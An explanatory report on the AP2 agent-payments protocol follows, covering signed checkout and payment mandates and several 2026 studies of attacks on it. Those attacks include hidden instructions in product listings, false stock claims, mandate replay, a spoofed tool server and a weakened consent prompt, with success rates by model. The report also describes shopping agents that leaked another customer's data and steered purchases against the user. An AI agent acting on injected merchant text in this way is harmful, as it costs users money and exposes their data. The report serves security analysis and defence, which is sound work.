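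The studies of approval prompts suggest that a user who has to approve the flight, the hotel and the hired car separately may stop reading the requests. One approval for the whole holiday avoids that, but it lets a compromised agent spend more. The user would need to see the total and the companies involved, and each company would need a way to check that the user had approved its charge as part of that total.

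## AP2: how signed mandates authorize a purchase

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets companies such as the airline and the hotel in that example check that the user approved their charges. The user signs a mandate, a statement of what an agent may buy and how much it may pay, and the companies check it before they act. Google announced AP2 in September 2025. In April 2026, it released version 0.2, which updated the rules for purchases an agent makes while the user is away. That month it also donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards.

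Version 0.2 of AP2 is still current. In *ActWithin*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it as documented on 20 November. In August, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, found no complete public deployment to study, so they built their own test system.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible. It therefore treats every language model and every agent as a potential attacker, as Dantuluri and Sundi did in designing their broker. Under AP2, several companies run ordinary code that checks each purchase against limits the user has signed, instead of trying to make the shopping agent trustworthy.

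### Five roles

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles:

| Role | Job | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping Agent | Finds products, fills the cart and makes the purchase | Expected |
| Merchant | Sets the terms of the checkout and completes the order | Allowed |
| Credential Provider | Releases a payment credential for the purchase, as a digital wallet might | Allowed |
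| Merchant Payment Processor | Takes the payment for the merchant | Allowed |
| Trusted Surface | Shows the user the terms and obtains consent | Forbidden |

A merchant may use a model to answer the Shopping Agent's questions, but the code that checks a mandate must be deterministic in every role.

The Trusted Surface can be a bank's app, a browser or a part of the shopping app that runs only ordinary code. Every later check compares the purchase with what the user signed there. If a model composed the screen, an injected instruction could make it display a limit of $100 while the user signed a mandate for $1,000. The later checks would all pass because the signature would be genuine. A bug can also make ordinary code display the wrong terms, so Aviv and colleagues list accurate display as a separate security requirement.

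One company may take several or all five roles. For example, the maker of a shopping app could also run the Trusted Surface and store the user's cards. This makes AP2 easier to deploy, but an intruder in that company's systems could defeat several checks at once.

### Checkout and Payment Mandates

A Checkout Mandate proves to the merchant that the agent may buy the goods. A Payment Mandate proves to the Credential Provider, the payment processor and any card network that the agent may pay for them. Each has an open form, which sets limits for a future transaction, and a closed form, which authorizes a particular one.

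If the user is present, the agent fills a cart and the user signs both closed mandates on the Trusted Surface. According to AP2, an ordinary online checkout can often do the same job. If the user will be absent, they sign open mandates in advance that set limits, and the agent later signs closed mandates within those limits. The rest of AP2 matters most when the user is absent, because nobody looks at the cart before payment.

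Version 0.1 used different names. According to *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), the user signed an Intent Mandate with a free-text goal, such as a shoe model and size. The merchant signed a Cart Mandate for a particular cart, and the user's wallet signed a Payment Mandate that authorized a card for that cart. The open mandates have replaced the Intent Mandate, and the closed Checkout Mandate has replaced the Cart Mandate. The Payment Mandate keeps its name but now also has an open form.

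The first version of AP2 already allowed unattended purchases. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* describes a detailed Intent Mandate that sets the rules for buying concert tickets, which the agent later uses to generate a Cart Mandate. Version 0.2 expresses these rules as typed constraints, such as a maximum amount in a stated currency, so ordinary code can check them without interpreting natural language.

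### Two ways to trust the user's signature

A merchant that receives a mandate needs a reason to believe that the user approved it. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two arrangements.

With a user credential, an issuer such as a bank gives the user's wallet a digital credential tied to a signing key. The wallet shows the user the mandate, obtains consent and signs it with that key. The merchant trusts the bank to issue credentials only to wallets that obtain consent properly, so it doesn't need to know the company behind each agent. AP2 uses the OID4VP standard for this, which the experimental A2A extension also uses. In AP2, the signed data includes the purchase terms, which answers the objection that proof of the treasurer's position doesn't show a bank how much the treasurer approved.

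With a trusted agent provider, the company that supplies the agent shows the mandate on its own Trusted Surface and signs it with its own key. The user needs no credential, but each merchant must decide which providers to trust. The signature shows only that the company vouches for the user's consent. AP2 requires the company to keep this key away from the agent and use it only through the Trusted Surface. Anyone who stole the key could sign mandates that users had not approved.

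### Authorizing a pair of shoes

Suppose a user wants running shoes for at most $100, from either of two shops, Alpha Shoes and Beta Sports. The user is about to board a plane and gives the agent one hour. The Shopping Agent drafts two open mandates. Simplified, the first looks like this:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.checkout.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "checkout.allowed_merchants",
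      "allowed": [
        { "id": "alpha", "name": "Alpha Shoes" },
        { "id": "beta", "name": "Beta Sports" }
      ] },
    { "type": "checkout.line_items",
      "items": [{
        "id": "shoes",
        "quantity": 1,
        "acceptable_items": [
          { "id": "runner-42", "title": "Running shoe, size 42" }
        ]
      }] }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": "the agent's public key" },
  "iat": 1785888000,
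  "exp": 1785891600
}
```

The second covers the payment:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range",
      "currency": "USD", "max": 10000 },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": ["Alpha Shoes", "Beta Sports"] },
    { "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "hash of the first mandate" }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": "the agent's public key" },
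  "iat": 1785888000,
  "exp": 1785891600
}
```

The vct field gives the type of mandate, and iat and exp give the times of issue and expiry, which are 3,600 seconds apart. The cnf (confirmation) field contains the agent's public key, which makes the mandate sender-constrained. The reference at the end of the second mandate links the payment to this shopping task.

The limit of 10,000 is in cents. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires a whole number of cents for this constraint, but its example gives a maximum of 100.50. If two companies read the unit differently, one could apply a limit 100 times the other's.

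The Trusted Surface displays both mandates, and after the user approves them with a fingerprint, it signs them and gives them to the agent. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish the task. One hour is enough for shoes that are in stock at the right price. The documentation describes another user who wants to buy shoes when the price falls below $100, which might take weeks. An attacker who took over the agent would then have weeks to use the mandate.

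### Selective disclosure

Alpha Shoes needs to know that it is on the list of permitted merchants, but it has no need to know that the user is also considering Beta Sports. AP2 handles this with selective disclosure. In the signed mandate, each shop appears only as a hash. The agent separately keeps the text behind each hash, together with a random value called a salt:

```
Signed list:       hash-1, hash-2
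Shown to Alpha:    [salt-1, "Alpha Shoes"]
Kept by the agent: [salt-2, "Beta Sports"]
```

Alpha hashes the text it receives, gets hash-1 and finds it in the signed list. It can't work out what hash-2 stands for, and the salt prevents it from guessing by hashing its competitors' names. The Trusted Surface can also add decoy hashes so Alpha can't count the alternatives.

A hijacked agent can't use this feature to widen its authority. The user's signature covers the list of hashes, so the agent can't add a shop, and a shop it doesn't reveal doesn't count as permitted. In AP2's example, the agent also can't hide the price limit separately from the rest of the Payment Mandate. But the agent chooses what to reveal, so a hijacked one could tell Alpha about Beta even though AP2 requires it to reveal only what the verifier needs.

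Dividing the terms between two mandates also helps privacy. The Credential Provider checks the price without seeing the cart, and the merchant checks the cart without needing the price limit. However, the payment credential, which may contain the Payment Mandate, passes through the merchant. Unless it is encrypted, Alpha could learn that the user was willing to pay $100.

A hash of the cart might also reveal its contents. If the same cart always produced the same signed checkout, someone could hash likely carts and compare the results. AP2 therefore tells merchants to use a signature method such as ECDSA, which includes a random value. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, which applies AP2 to the Universal Commerce Protocol for online shopping, points out that the rules are inconsistent, because one passage forbids methods without a random value while another allows them if the checkout itself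 contains enough randomness.

### Buying the shoes

The user is now on the plane, and the agent finds the shoes at Alpha for $95:

1. Alpha creates a checkout listing the shoes, the price and the total, and signs it.
2. The agent's software computes a hash of the signed checkout. It puts the checkout and the hash in a closed Checkout Mandate. It puts the same hash in a closed Payment Mandate, along with Alpha's name, the amount and the card.
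3. It signs both closed mandates with the agent's private key. Each signature also covers a hash that ties the closed mandate to its open one, the intended recipient and a random number.
4. It sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the Credential Provider, which checks them and returns a payment token for this purchase.
5. It sends the token and the two Checkout Mandates to Alpha, which checks the mandates and passes the token to its payment processor.
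6. The processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout, and takes the $95.
7. The processor signs a Payment Receipt and Alpha signs a Checkout Receipt. Each receipt contains the hash of the closed mandate it answers.

The three verifiers check different things:

| Verifier | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Credential Provider, and the card network if involved | The signatures on the Payment Mandates, the $100 limit and the permitted payees |
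| Alpha Shoes | The signatures on the Checkout Mandates, the hash of its own latest checkout, the permitted merchants and the permitted items |
| Payment processor | That the payment token covers this checkout and belongs to the same shopping task |

Every item in the cart must match an entry in the mandate, so if a hijacked agent added a $4 pair of socks, Alpha would have to refuse the order even though the total was under $100. A verifier must also refuse a mandate that contains a constraint it doesn't recognize. It can return an error that brings the user back to approve the purchase directly.

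UCP adds a safeguard that A2A's optional card signatures lack. Once the merchant and the shopping platform have agreed to use AP2, the merchant must refuse any order that arrives without a Checkout Mandate. This doesn't help if an attacker can prevent them from agreeing to use AP2.

If the user later disputes the charge, an investigator can collect the mandates and receipts, recompute the hashes and confirm that they all refer to the same checkout. That shows which terms the user signed and what each company accepted. AP2 doesn't specify who bears the loss, how long companies must keep the records or how a payment company can obtain the Checkout Mandate from the merchant. The records also can't show whether the user understood the terms or whether the agent chose well within them.

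### A larger cart, a swapped checkout and a stolen mandate

Suppose the price rises to $112 and a hijacked agent tries to buy the shoes anyway. Alpha finds nothing wrong, because its mandate contains no price limit. The Credential Provider compares 11,200 cents with the limit of 10,000, refuses to issue a token and returns a signed error receipt.

The agent might instead write $95 in the Payment Mandate and leave the cart at $112. The Credential Provider would accept this because it sees only a hash of the cart. The token would cover less than the total, and the processor is responsible for checking that the token matches the checkout. If the processor missed the difference, Alpha would receive $17 too little, but the user would pay only $95.

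In another attack, someone swaps in a gift card checkout from the same shop after the agent has signed for the shoes. Alpha computes the hash of its latest checkout, finds that it differs from the one in the mandate and refuses the order. An attacker who also had a valid Checkout Mandate for the gift card would pass Alpha's check. But the Payment Mandate would still contain the hash of the shoe checkout, so the processor would refuse the payment.

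A thief who copies the open mandates from a log file can't use them without the agent's private key, which is needed to sign the closed mandates. A thief who steals a closed Payment Mandate can use it only to pay for the checkout whose hash it contains. An attacker at level 4 also has the key and can sign new closed mandates, but only for these shoes, at these two shops, and for up to $100 per purchase. The mandates expire after an hour.

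An attacker at level 3 has the same freedom if the software around the model signs whatever the model proposes. They could make the agent pay $100 at Alpha for shoes that cost $80 at Beta. AP2 is designed on the assumption that an injected instruction can lead to a poor choice like this, and it relies on the mandate's constraints to limit the damage. But the agent drafts the mandate, so an attacker who already controls the agent at that stage can make it propose a limit of $1,000, and the user has to notice the figure on the Trusted Surface.

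### Two $95 purchases

Now suppose the hijacked agent orders the shoes from both shops at $95 each. It signs one pair of closed mandates for Alpha and another for Beta, all based on the same open mandates. Each shop sees a valid order for permitted shoes. The Credential Provider receives two Payment Mandates, each below $100 and for a permitted payee. If every company checks each purchase only on its own, the user pays $190 and gets two pairs of shoes.

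AP2 prohibits a Shopping Agent from presenting an open mandate again until it has received a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. AP2 allows the Credential Provider, the card network and the processor to refuse overlapping mandates or cancel an earlier payment token, but doesn't require them to. The mandatory part of the defence therefore depends on the agent, which AP2 treats as a potential attacker.

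AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* makes this worse by requiring the "non-deterministic portion" of the Shopping Agent, which is the language model, to avoid signing overlapping mandates. The implementation advice elsewhere in the documentation more sensibly suggests that deterministic code check each closed mandate before signing it. Such code could hold the agent's key, record that it had signed for Alpha and refuse to sign for Beta. It would read the receipts and verify their signatures itself, so that a hijacked model couldn't falsely report that Alpha had rejected the order.

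With signing code like that, an attacker at level 3 gets one pair of shoes. An attacker at level 4 bypasses the code by using the stolen key on another machine, so only the verifiers' optional checks remain. Merchants and payment companies also can't tell from a signature whether an agent has such code, because the signatures look the same when a careless developer lets the model call the signing function directly.

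For their analysis, Aviv and colleagues set a stricter requirement that verifiers accept each closed mandate only once, and accept several closed mandates under one open mandate only where its terms permit repeated use. The Credential Provider could enforce this easily because both Payment Mandates refer to the same open mandate. It would only need to store the hash of that open mandate for an hour.

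If the Credential Provider refused any second attempt, an honest agent couldn't try Beta when Alpha ran out of stock after the provider had issued a token. The provider could instead cancel the first token before issuing another, which AP2 already permits. Cancelling would also help honest agents when Alpha doesn't send the receipt AP2 requires. They have to wait for a rejection before trying again, so without an answer from Alpha they can't go to Beta before the mandate expires.

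### Budgets and counts

A mandate can include terms that require a verifier to check earlier purchases. A budget sets a maximum total, and a verifier must refuse any payment that would exceed it. With a budget of $100, a first payment of $95 would leave $5, so a second $95 payment would fail. A recurrence constraint limits how often and how many times the agent may use the mandate, such as monthly for a year. AP2's example of a shoe purchase includes neither a budget nor a recurrence constraint.

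These AP2 terms are meant for repeated purchases, so they fit a single purchase imperfectly. A verifier must accept a payment if the permitted number of uses is greater than or equal to "the current occurrences". The definition doesn't specify whether the current occurrences include the payment under review. If they exclude it, a limit of one use would allow two payments.

A budget alone can also allow too much. If the shoes cost $50, a hijacked agent could buy two pairs without exceeding $100. Zheng and colleagues describe a related case in which a finance agent has to make four payments, of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer has approved an alternative recipient for each payment but allows only one change, and the correct change is to the payment of 12.

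A spending cap on the alternative recipients must be at least 12 units to allow the correct change. A hijacked agent can then send 12 units to the old recipient and 4 to each of the three wrong alternatives, misdirecting 24 units in total. If the system instead permits one change of any size, the worst case falls to 16 units. Zheng and colleagues tested their method with MetaMask's software for cryptocurrency payments and have not connected it to AP2.

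Budgets and counts require verifiers to keep a shared record. If the agent paid Alpha with a card from one Credential Provider and Beta with a card from another, each provider would see a single $95 payment within the budget. AP2 lets the user prevent this by restricting the mandate to one card. The provider also has to handle simultaneous requests one at a time, as Muruaga's gateway does.

The timing of the provider's update to the record also matters. AP2 adds a payment to the budget's total once the verifier approves it, while Zheng and colleagues count only payments that go through. Suppose that, under AP2's rule, the provider approves $95 for Alpha, and Alpha then cancels the order. Unless the provider corrects the total, the budget has only $5 left, which is too little to buy the shoes from the other shop.

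A single mandate also can't cover a shopping list split between shops. The rule on items compares the whole list with one cart, so a user who wants shoes from Alpha and socks from Beta needs two Checkout Mandates. According to AP2's documentation, supporting split orders would first require a way to prevent duplicates.

### Shopping agents with sub-agents

In principle, one Shopping Agent could pass a mandate to another under AP2, but the current specification does not cover this. A Shopping Agent may still consist of several agents internally. Aviv and colleagues describe one that has an orchestrator and separate sub-agents for monitoring, purchasing and consent, but looks like a single agent with one key from the outside.

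The safest arrangement under version 0.2 keeps that key in signing code next to the orchestrator and lets sub-agents only search and propose carts. A hijacked sub-agent could recommend the more expensive shop, but it couldn't sign anything. The signing code would compare the sub-agent's proposal with the mandate and approve at most one purchase.

A developer might instead copy the key to every sub-agent so that each can buy on its own. Verifiers could then no longer tell which sub-agent had signed, and a thief would have more places to steal the key from. Two sub-agents could also order from Alpha and Beta at the same moment, before either received a receipt. Aviv and colleagues raise their severity score for mandate reuse from 6.3 to 6.7 out of 10 when several agents can present the same authorization at once.

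Separate keys would need separate mandates. The user could sign one for each sub-agent, but only while present, when the orchestrator may not yet have selected the sub-agents it will need. Two mandates of $100 each would also authorize $200 in total.

A better solution would let the orchestrator attenuate the mandate, as in Biscuit, by signing a narrower open mandate that names the sub-agent's key. The narrower mandate might cover the same shoes but only from Alpha. The sub-agent would sign the closed mandate and present the whole chain. Under AP2's general rules, verifiers are already supposed to evaluate the constraints in every open mandate they receive, so the user's $100 limit would still apply.

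AP2 doesn't define such a chain for shopping agents, so a merchant or Credential Provider doesn't have to accept one. An orchestrator can find an outside company's shopping agent through A2A and ask it to buy the shoes, but has no standard way to give that agent a mandate it can use with its own key.

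## Attacks on AP2: valid signatures on purchases the user did not want

Four research teams published attacks on AP2 in 2026, two on version 0.1 and two on version 0.2, and none forged a signature. Most of the attacks influence the shopping agent before anyone signs, so the resulting mandates are valid and later checks are unlikely to catch the problem.

### Hidden instructions in a product description

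Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, tested version 0.1 in the mode where the user is present and approves the cart. Their system had separate agents for the shopper, the merchant, the payment processor and the Credential Provider, all running Gemini 2.5 Flash. They gave it a single task, to find basketball shoes for outdoor use, and ran it ten times in each of three conditions:

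- With no attack, an irrelevant product never came first.
- When one product's description told the agent to rank that product first, it came first in all ten trials. In six of them it clearly conflicted with the user's preferences, such as the brand.
- When a malicious user claimed another customer's identity, the agents revealed that customer's data in two trials and partly tried to in three more.

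Ten trials are too few to estimate the rates precisely, since two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 51%. The ranking result is clearer, but the user still has to approve the cart before the top-ranked product is bought.

The data leak happened because a model determined whose details to fetch, and it had little to do with mandates. Debi and colleagues recommend checking such requests in code outside the model. Code that compared the requested account with the logged-in one would have blocked the leak every time.

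### Reusing a valid mandate

In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay examined how a version 0.1 mandate can be reused after signing. An agent may send it twice because the first request timed out, or an attacker may copy it from a debugging log and send it to a different merchant. The researchers simulated a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry dates, which they took to be all that AP2 required, and it accepted every such request.

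They then put a gateway in front of the merchant to make two further checks. Each mandate contains a nonce, a single-use random number, and the gateway refuses any nonce it has already recorded. Each mandate also contains a hash of its context (the task, the agent, the merchant and the type of operation), which the gateway compares with the request it receives.

| Gateway's checks | Same request sent again | Mandate sent elsewhere |
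|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | Accepted | Accepted |
| With the nonce | Refused | Accepted |
| With the context hash | Accepted | Refused |
| With both | Refused | Refused |

In a simulation with one verifier, verification took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 requests a second. Checking the signature, which any verifier has to do, took about 2.5 milliseconds of that, and the two extra checks added only about 1.2. Verification would probably take longer if several payment companies had to share a record of used nonces.

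Version 0.2, released two months later, blocked most of the redirected mandates by tying each closed mandate to one checkout. Repeated use of an open mandate remains a weakness because AP2 does not require verifiers to check for it. Lan and colleagues designed their gateway to store each nonce for 60 seconds and reject older mandates. For an open mandate to buy once a price falls, a gateway would have to store the nonce for weeks.

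The gateway also cannot help when prompt injection leads a legitimate agent to obtain a valid mandate for the wrong purchase. The paper leaves that problem to other defences.

### Forty-eight threats in five kinds of deployment

AP2 does not prescribe how a company should arrange its agents and tools, although the arrangement affects what an attacker can reach. In August, Aviv and colleagues published an analysis of version 0.2 that distinguishes five kinds of deployment:

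| Deployment | Main risk it adds |
|---|---|
| One shopping agent and one merchant agent | The baseline, as in Google's samples |
| The same, with a separate tool server for each | False tool descriptions and results |
| Several sub-agents on each side | Attacks and errors that spread between sub-agents |
| A marketplace | One visible merchant conceals the actual seller |
| One tool server shared by both sides | A single compromised server influences buyer and seller |

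The paper lists 48 threats and scores each from 0 to 10. Each score is the average of a conventional severity rating and a rating for features of agents, such as autonomy and unpredictability, multiplied by 0.97 because the attacks are prototypes. For example, poisoning an agent's context before it drafts a mandate scores (8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97, or 7.2. A score of 7.0 or more is rated high, and eight threats reached that level in at least one deployment.

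The formula gives higher scores to attacks that work through a model. Replaying a mandate has a higher conventional severity than poisoning the context (8.9 against 8.3), but it scores only 6.3 in the baseline deployment because its rating for agent features is lower. A company deciding what to fix first should therefore not treat the eight high ratings as a list of the most costly attacks.

To test the scoring, eight experts from universities and companies independently rated 15 threats each, using the same rules. Of the 120 ratings, 111 fell in the same severity band as the original. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.80, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.52 to 0.98. This is some evidence that different people can apply the rules consistently, but it doesn't show whether the rules measure danger well, because the experts had to use the given formula.

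### A consent sub-agent that stops objecting

Aviv and colleagues demonstrated five attacks on their own testbed. Together, the attacks cover the eight high-rated threats. In one, a user wants a shopping agent with several sub-agents to buy a camera for at most $50 while the user is away. A consent sub-agent compares each draft mandate with the user's request.

1. An update changes the consent sub-agent's prompt. The old prompt told it to raise an alarm whenever a mandate exceeded the user's limit or left out a restriction. The new one lets it accept differences that the context seems to justify.
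2. A malicious merchant adds terms to its catalogue. They claim that a $50 purchase may need authorization for up to $80, and that the payee will be settled at checkout.
3. The merchant's quote tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and no payee. The shopping agent's software copies this into the open Payment Mandate, which now has an $80 limit and no list of permitted payees.
4. The consent sub-agent accepts the merchant's explanation and raises no alarm.
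5. The Trusted Surface describes a camera expected to cost $50. It presents the $80 limit and the unrestricted payee as room for adjustment at checkout, and the user approves.
6. The merchant charges $80 for the camera. The agent signs the closed mandates, and every verifier accepts them because $80 is within the signed limit.

The attack works only if someone weakens the prompt and the user approves a screen that discloses the $80 limit. The merchant doesn't have to weaken the prompt, since it could take advantage of a careless update. The attacker also doesn't need the agent's keys or full control of any agent. The safeguard existed only as a prompt, so a routine change of wording removed it.

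Aviv and colleagues recommend that ordinary code enforce the rule and that the Trusted Surface reject a limit above the user's own. Comparing the $80 limit with the user's $50 would stop this attack, however persuasive the merchant's terms were. The code would still need to get the $50 figure from a source the merchant cannot influence. If a model extracts it from a conversation that includes the catalogue, the attacker has another chance to change it.

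### A confused Credential Provider

In another demonstration, a camera store and its competitor use the same payments platform. Their agents and the Credential Provider all reach their tools through one shared system, where the competitor is allowed to run a tool server.

A competitor offers a price-quote tool with almost the same name as the genuine one. The shopping agent sends some of its requests to the wrong server, which returns correct prices so that nobody notices. Each request also includes the identifier of a live transaction, which the competitor uses to call tools that only the Credential Provider should use. The provider carries out the call because it came through a merchant's legitimate connection, without checking whether a merchant may use those tools.

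This makes the Credential Provider a confused deputy. Tying each tool to one server and requiring callers to prove their role with a signature would fix the problem. Better resistance to prompt injection would not help, because the false tool and the later calls need not contain any malicious text.

The remaining three demonstrations also exploit information that the mandates do not protect:

- A payments company stores approvals for many merchants together without recording which merchant each belongs to. One merchant uses old transaction references to collect payment tokens belonging to a rival's customers.
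- An attacker gives the shopping agent a false Agent Card with an AP2 address that differs from the real one by a single character. The agent accepts it and falls back to version 0.1, losing the newer protections against replay.
- A fraudster with a stolen card runs their own shopping agent and reports that the cardholder has already passed an extra identity check. AP2's documentation describes such risk data as something the Trusted Surface collects, but in the reference implementation the shopping agent fills it in.

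The same team built the testbed and the attacks, so the demonstrations show what can go wrong but not how often real deployments will have these weaknesses. Aviv and colleagues also wrote a scanner to help companies look for them. It found all six threats planted in the testbed with a shared tool server, but only three of five in the one with sub-agents. The two it missed were poisoned context, which is central to the camera attack, and sub-agents whose steps are each valid but together produce a mandate broader than the user intended.

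### Three attacks through a merchant's text

In September, Louck, Dvir and Stulman published *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, which measures how often such manipulation works. They tested Google's version 0.2 sample shopping agent for purchases made with the user present. The attacker is a merchant who controls only its own product listings and the carts it signs.

| Attack | What the merchant's text changes | Model | Success |
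|---|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | Whose payment methods the agent looks up | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90% of 50 |
| Branded Whisper | The items, prices or total in the cart | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% of 50 |
| Selection Whisper | Which of the displayed products the agent recommends | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% of 90 |

In Vault Whisper, unlike the data leak that Debi and colleagues found, the user is honest. A product description contains an instruction to fetch a second person's payment methods, and the agent follows it by passing that person's email address to the Credential Provider. The provider returns a label such as the card type and last four digits, not the full card number. Google accepted this as a bug of moderate severity, but the leak still worked on the current sample when Louck and colleagues wrote their paper.

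The three percentages come from tests on two models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is the sample agent's default, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is its successor. Selection Whisper succeeded only 23.3% of the time on the default, so the newer model was much more vulnerable to it.

The researchers also improved their wording over three rounds. Vault Whisper's success rate rose from 32% to 60% to 90%, and Branded Whisper's from 14% to 34% to 56%. The final rates are a fair estimate of what a persistent attacker could achieve against an undefended agent, but a single careless attempt would succeed less often.

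### Why a false fact can work where an order fails

A command in a product description is out of place, since a shop has no reason to tell a customer's agent whose payment details to fetch. Developers also train models to distrust commands that appear in data. Selection Whisper uses a claim instead of a command, which might be that the cheaper product has been discontinued and replaced by a more expensive one.

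Product listings should contain this sort of information. An agent that ignored every statement about stock would keep trying to buy unavailable products, so the agent has to judge whether this statement is true, usually with only the merchant's word as evidence. CaMeL could label the statement as untrusted, but an agent that compares products has to rely on merchants' descriptions at some point.

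The measurements support this explanation. When a listing contained an explicit instruction to promote a product, recent Claude Opus models followed it in 3.3% to 4.4% of 90 scenarios, and xAI's Grok models in 52.2% and 58.9%. In separate tests, 27 models from six organizations acted on a false fact 71.8% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the instruction in 7 of 90 scenarios (7.8%) and acted on the false fact in 9 of 32 (28.1%). The two sets of tests also used different scenarios, so the type of text may not explain the whole gap.

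A person shopping on the website could fall for the same false claim, but they might also notice that the cheaper shoes are still on sale. A user who delegates the search sees only what the agent reports.

### Seventeen Google models and two from other companies

Selection Whisper worked on all seventeen Google models that Louck and colleagues tested, with success rates from 23.3% to 73.3%. They also tested one model each from OpenAI and Anthropic.

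| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.2% |

More capable models did not reliably resist the attacks better. Google's Pro models were among the more vulnerable, while the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the most resistant of the seventeen models tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an attack success rate of 61.9% when the researchers let it finish its replies. Its initial rate was zero because a length limit had cut off the replies before they named a product.

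Claude Opus 5 treated the claim as something to verify. It declined to recommend the unfamiliar expensive brand, checked the stock with the merchant or suggested a third product. Asking the merchant helps little when the merchant wrote the false claim, but the other two responses avoid the purchase. The 1.2% result shows that a model can resist this attack without refusing to shop. But a payment company that receives a mandate cannot tell from the signature which model chose the product.

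The attack also works without AP2. The false claim changed the choice in 30 of 30 trials on uAgents, another framework for building agents, and in 29 of 30 on the CoralOS marketplace system. Without the claim, neither system chose the more expensive product in any of 30 trials.

Google's consumer assistant refused to follow the strongest version of the claim all eight times the researchers pasted it into the chat. When the assistant fetched the same text from a web page, it followed the claim in all 12 trials. Three other wordings succeeded in 7, 11 and 12 of 12 trials, and a page without a false claim never changed the recommendation. The assistant's protection seems to cover text the user enters but not text the assistant retrieves, and it would normally get a merchant's text by retrieving it.

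### What A-VIP blocks

Louck and colleagues propose a defence called A-VIP (AP2 Verified-Intent Protection). It uses ordinary code to check the agent's actions and does not depend on recognizing malicious text.

To counter Vault Whisper, A-VIP removes the email address from the agent's request. The agent sends only its session identifier, and the Credential Provider identifies the user from the login. The provider then returns a single-use token tied to one cart and one merchant. The researchers checked this design with a program that explores every possible state of a small model, and found no sequence of steps that leaked another user's details. They acknowledge that the provider could also stop the leak with a simpler check, by refusing requests for any account except the logged-in one.

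To defend against Branded Whisper, A-VIP records each product and price when the agent displays them, then compares the final cart with that record. It rejects an item the user was not shown, a changed price, a quantity larger than the user requested, a total that does not add up or a different payee. In the tests, it caught all seven types of altered cart.

Louck and colleagues report no false alarms from these checks. That is plausible, because the checks compare numbers and identifiers instead of interpreting language, but they measured this on only 68 carts, all of which matched their listings. A real shop may change a price between listing and checkout for honest reasons, and A-VIP would reject that cart too.

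A-VIP assumes that the shopping agent is honest, although a merchant's text may mislead the agent's model. If the model has any part in writing the record of what the user saw, an attacker with level 3 control could falsify that record, and the comparison would then approve the altered cart. The defence holds at that level only if ordinary code saves the merchant's listing directly.

### What A-VIP only flags

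Under Selection Whisper, the agent chooses a real product at its displayed price, so A-VIP's structural checks accepted all 68 carts that the attack had influenced. As a fallback, A-VIP asks the user to confirm when the chosen product costs more than the cheapest one that meets the request, and this rule flagged all 68 carts.

The same rule also flags many legitimate purchases. Louck and colleagues tested A-VIP on 24 honest requests for which the more expensive product was the right choice. It asked for confirmation in all 16 where the user had not stated a budget, and in none of the 8 where the user had. They conclude that stating a budget removes the unnecessary questions without weakening the protection.

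That conclusion seems too optimistic. If A-VIP treats a budget as permission to spend up to that amount, a user with a $100 budget gets no warning when a false claim moves the agent from an $80 pair of shoes to a $95 pair. A worse product also passes without a warning if it costs the same as the cheapest alternative. When a warning does appear, it helps only if the user investigates instead of clicking "OK".

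A-VIP also includes a scanner that looks for suspicious wording in listings. It blocked none of 1,000 ordinary carts, but wrongly blocked 12% of 50 deliberately difficult texts. When other models rewrote the malicious instructions to avoid detection, 79% of the Branded Whisper instructions and 17% of the Vault Whisper instructions got past the scanner. Louck and colleagues therefore treat it as a secondary measure.

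### Do AP2's limits contain the damage?

AP2 relies on the user's constraints to keep the damage from a hijacked agent's bad choices "strictly bounded". Louck and colleagues object that the sample agent they tested leaves the constraints empty, and that the software then accepts any purchase.

The objection is weaker than it sounds. In that mode, the user is present and signs closed mandates for a finished cart. AP2's specification requires verifiers to check constraints only when a purchase includes open mandates, so the safeguard here is the user's review of the cart. No real users took part in the experiments, so the 56% for Branded Whisper does not show how many people would have noticed an altered cart and refused to sign. A careful user could spot an extra item but would have more trouble with Selection Whisper, because the screen accurately shows the product and price but not that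 the reason for choosing the product was false.

Vault Whisper is a clearer exception to AP2's claim. When the user is present, the agent looks up payment methods before it drafts any mandate, so there are no constraints to enforce yet. The specification makes the Credential Provider responsible for checking that an agent may access a payment credential, but the sample provider falls short of this by accepting an email address that the agent supplies. The leak is therefore easier to fix than a flaw in the mandates, but developers who copy the sample will reproduce it.

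The constraints work better where an agent fills them in, as Google's sample for absent users does. Louck and colleagues applied its two limits, a list of permitted payees and a maximum amount, to manipulated purchases from the tests with 27 models:

| What the false claim caused | Cases | Effect of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to a different payee | 634 | The list of payees stopped all of them |
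| A higher price at checkout | 534 | A maximum equal to the displayed price stopped all of them |
| A more expensive product | 567 | A tight maximum stopped all of them, but a generous one would not |
| An extra item at the same total | 597 | Neither limit stopped any |

AP2's constraint on the items in a cart, which this comparison did not include, should also stop an extra item listed on a separate line, but it would not stop an accessory that the merchant sells as part of the main product under a single code.

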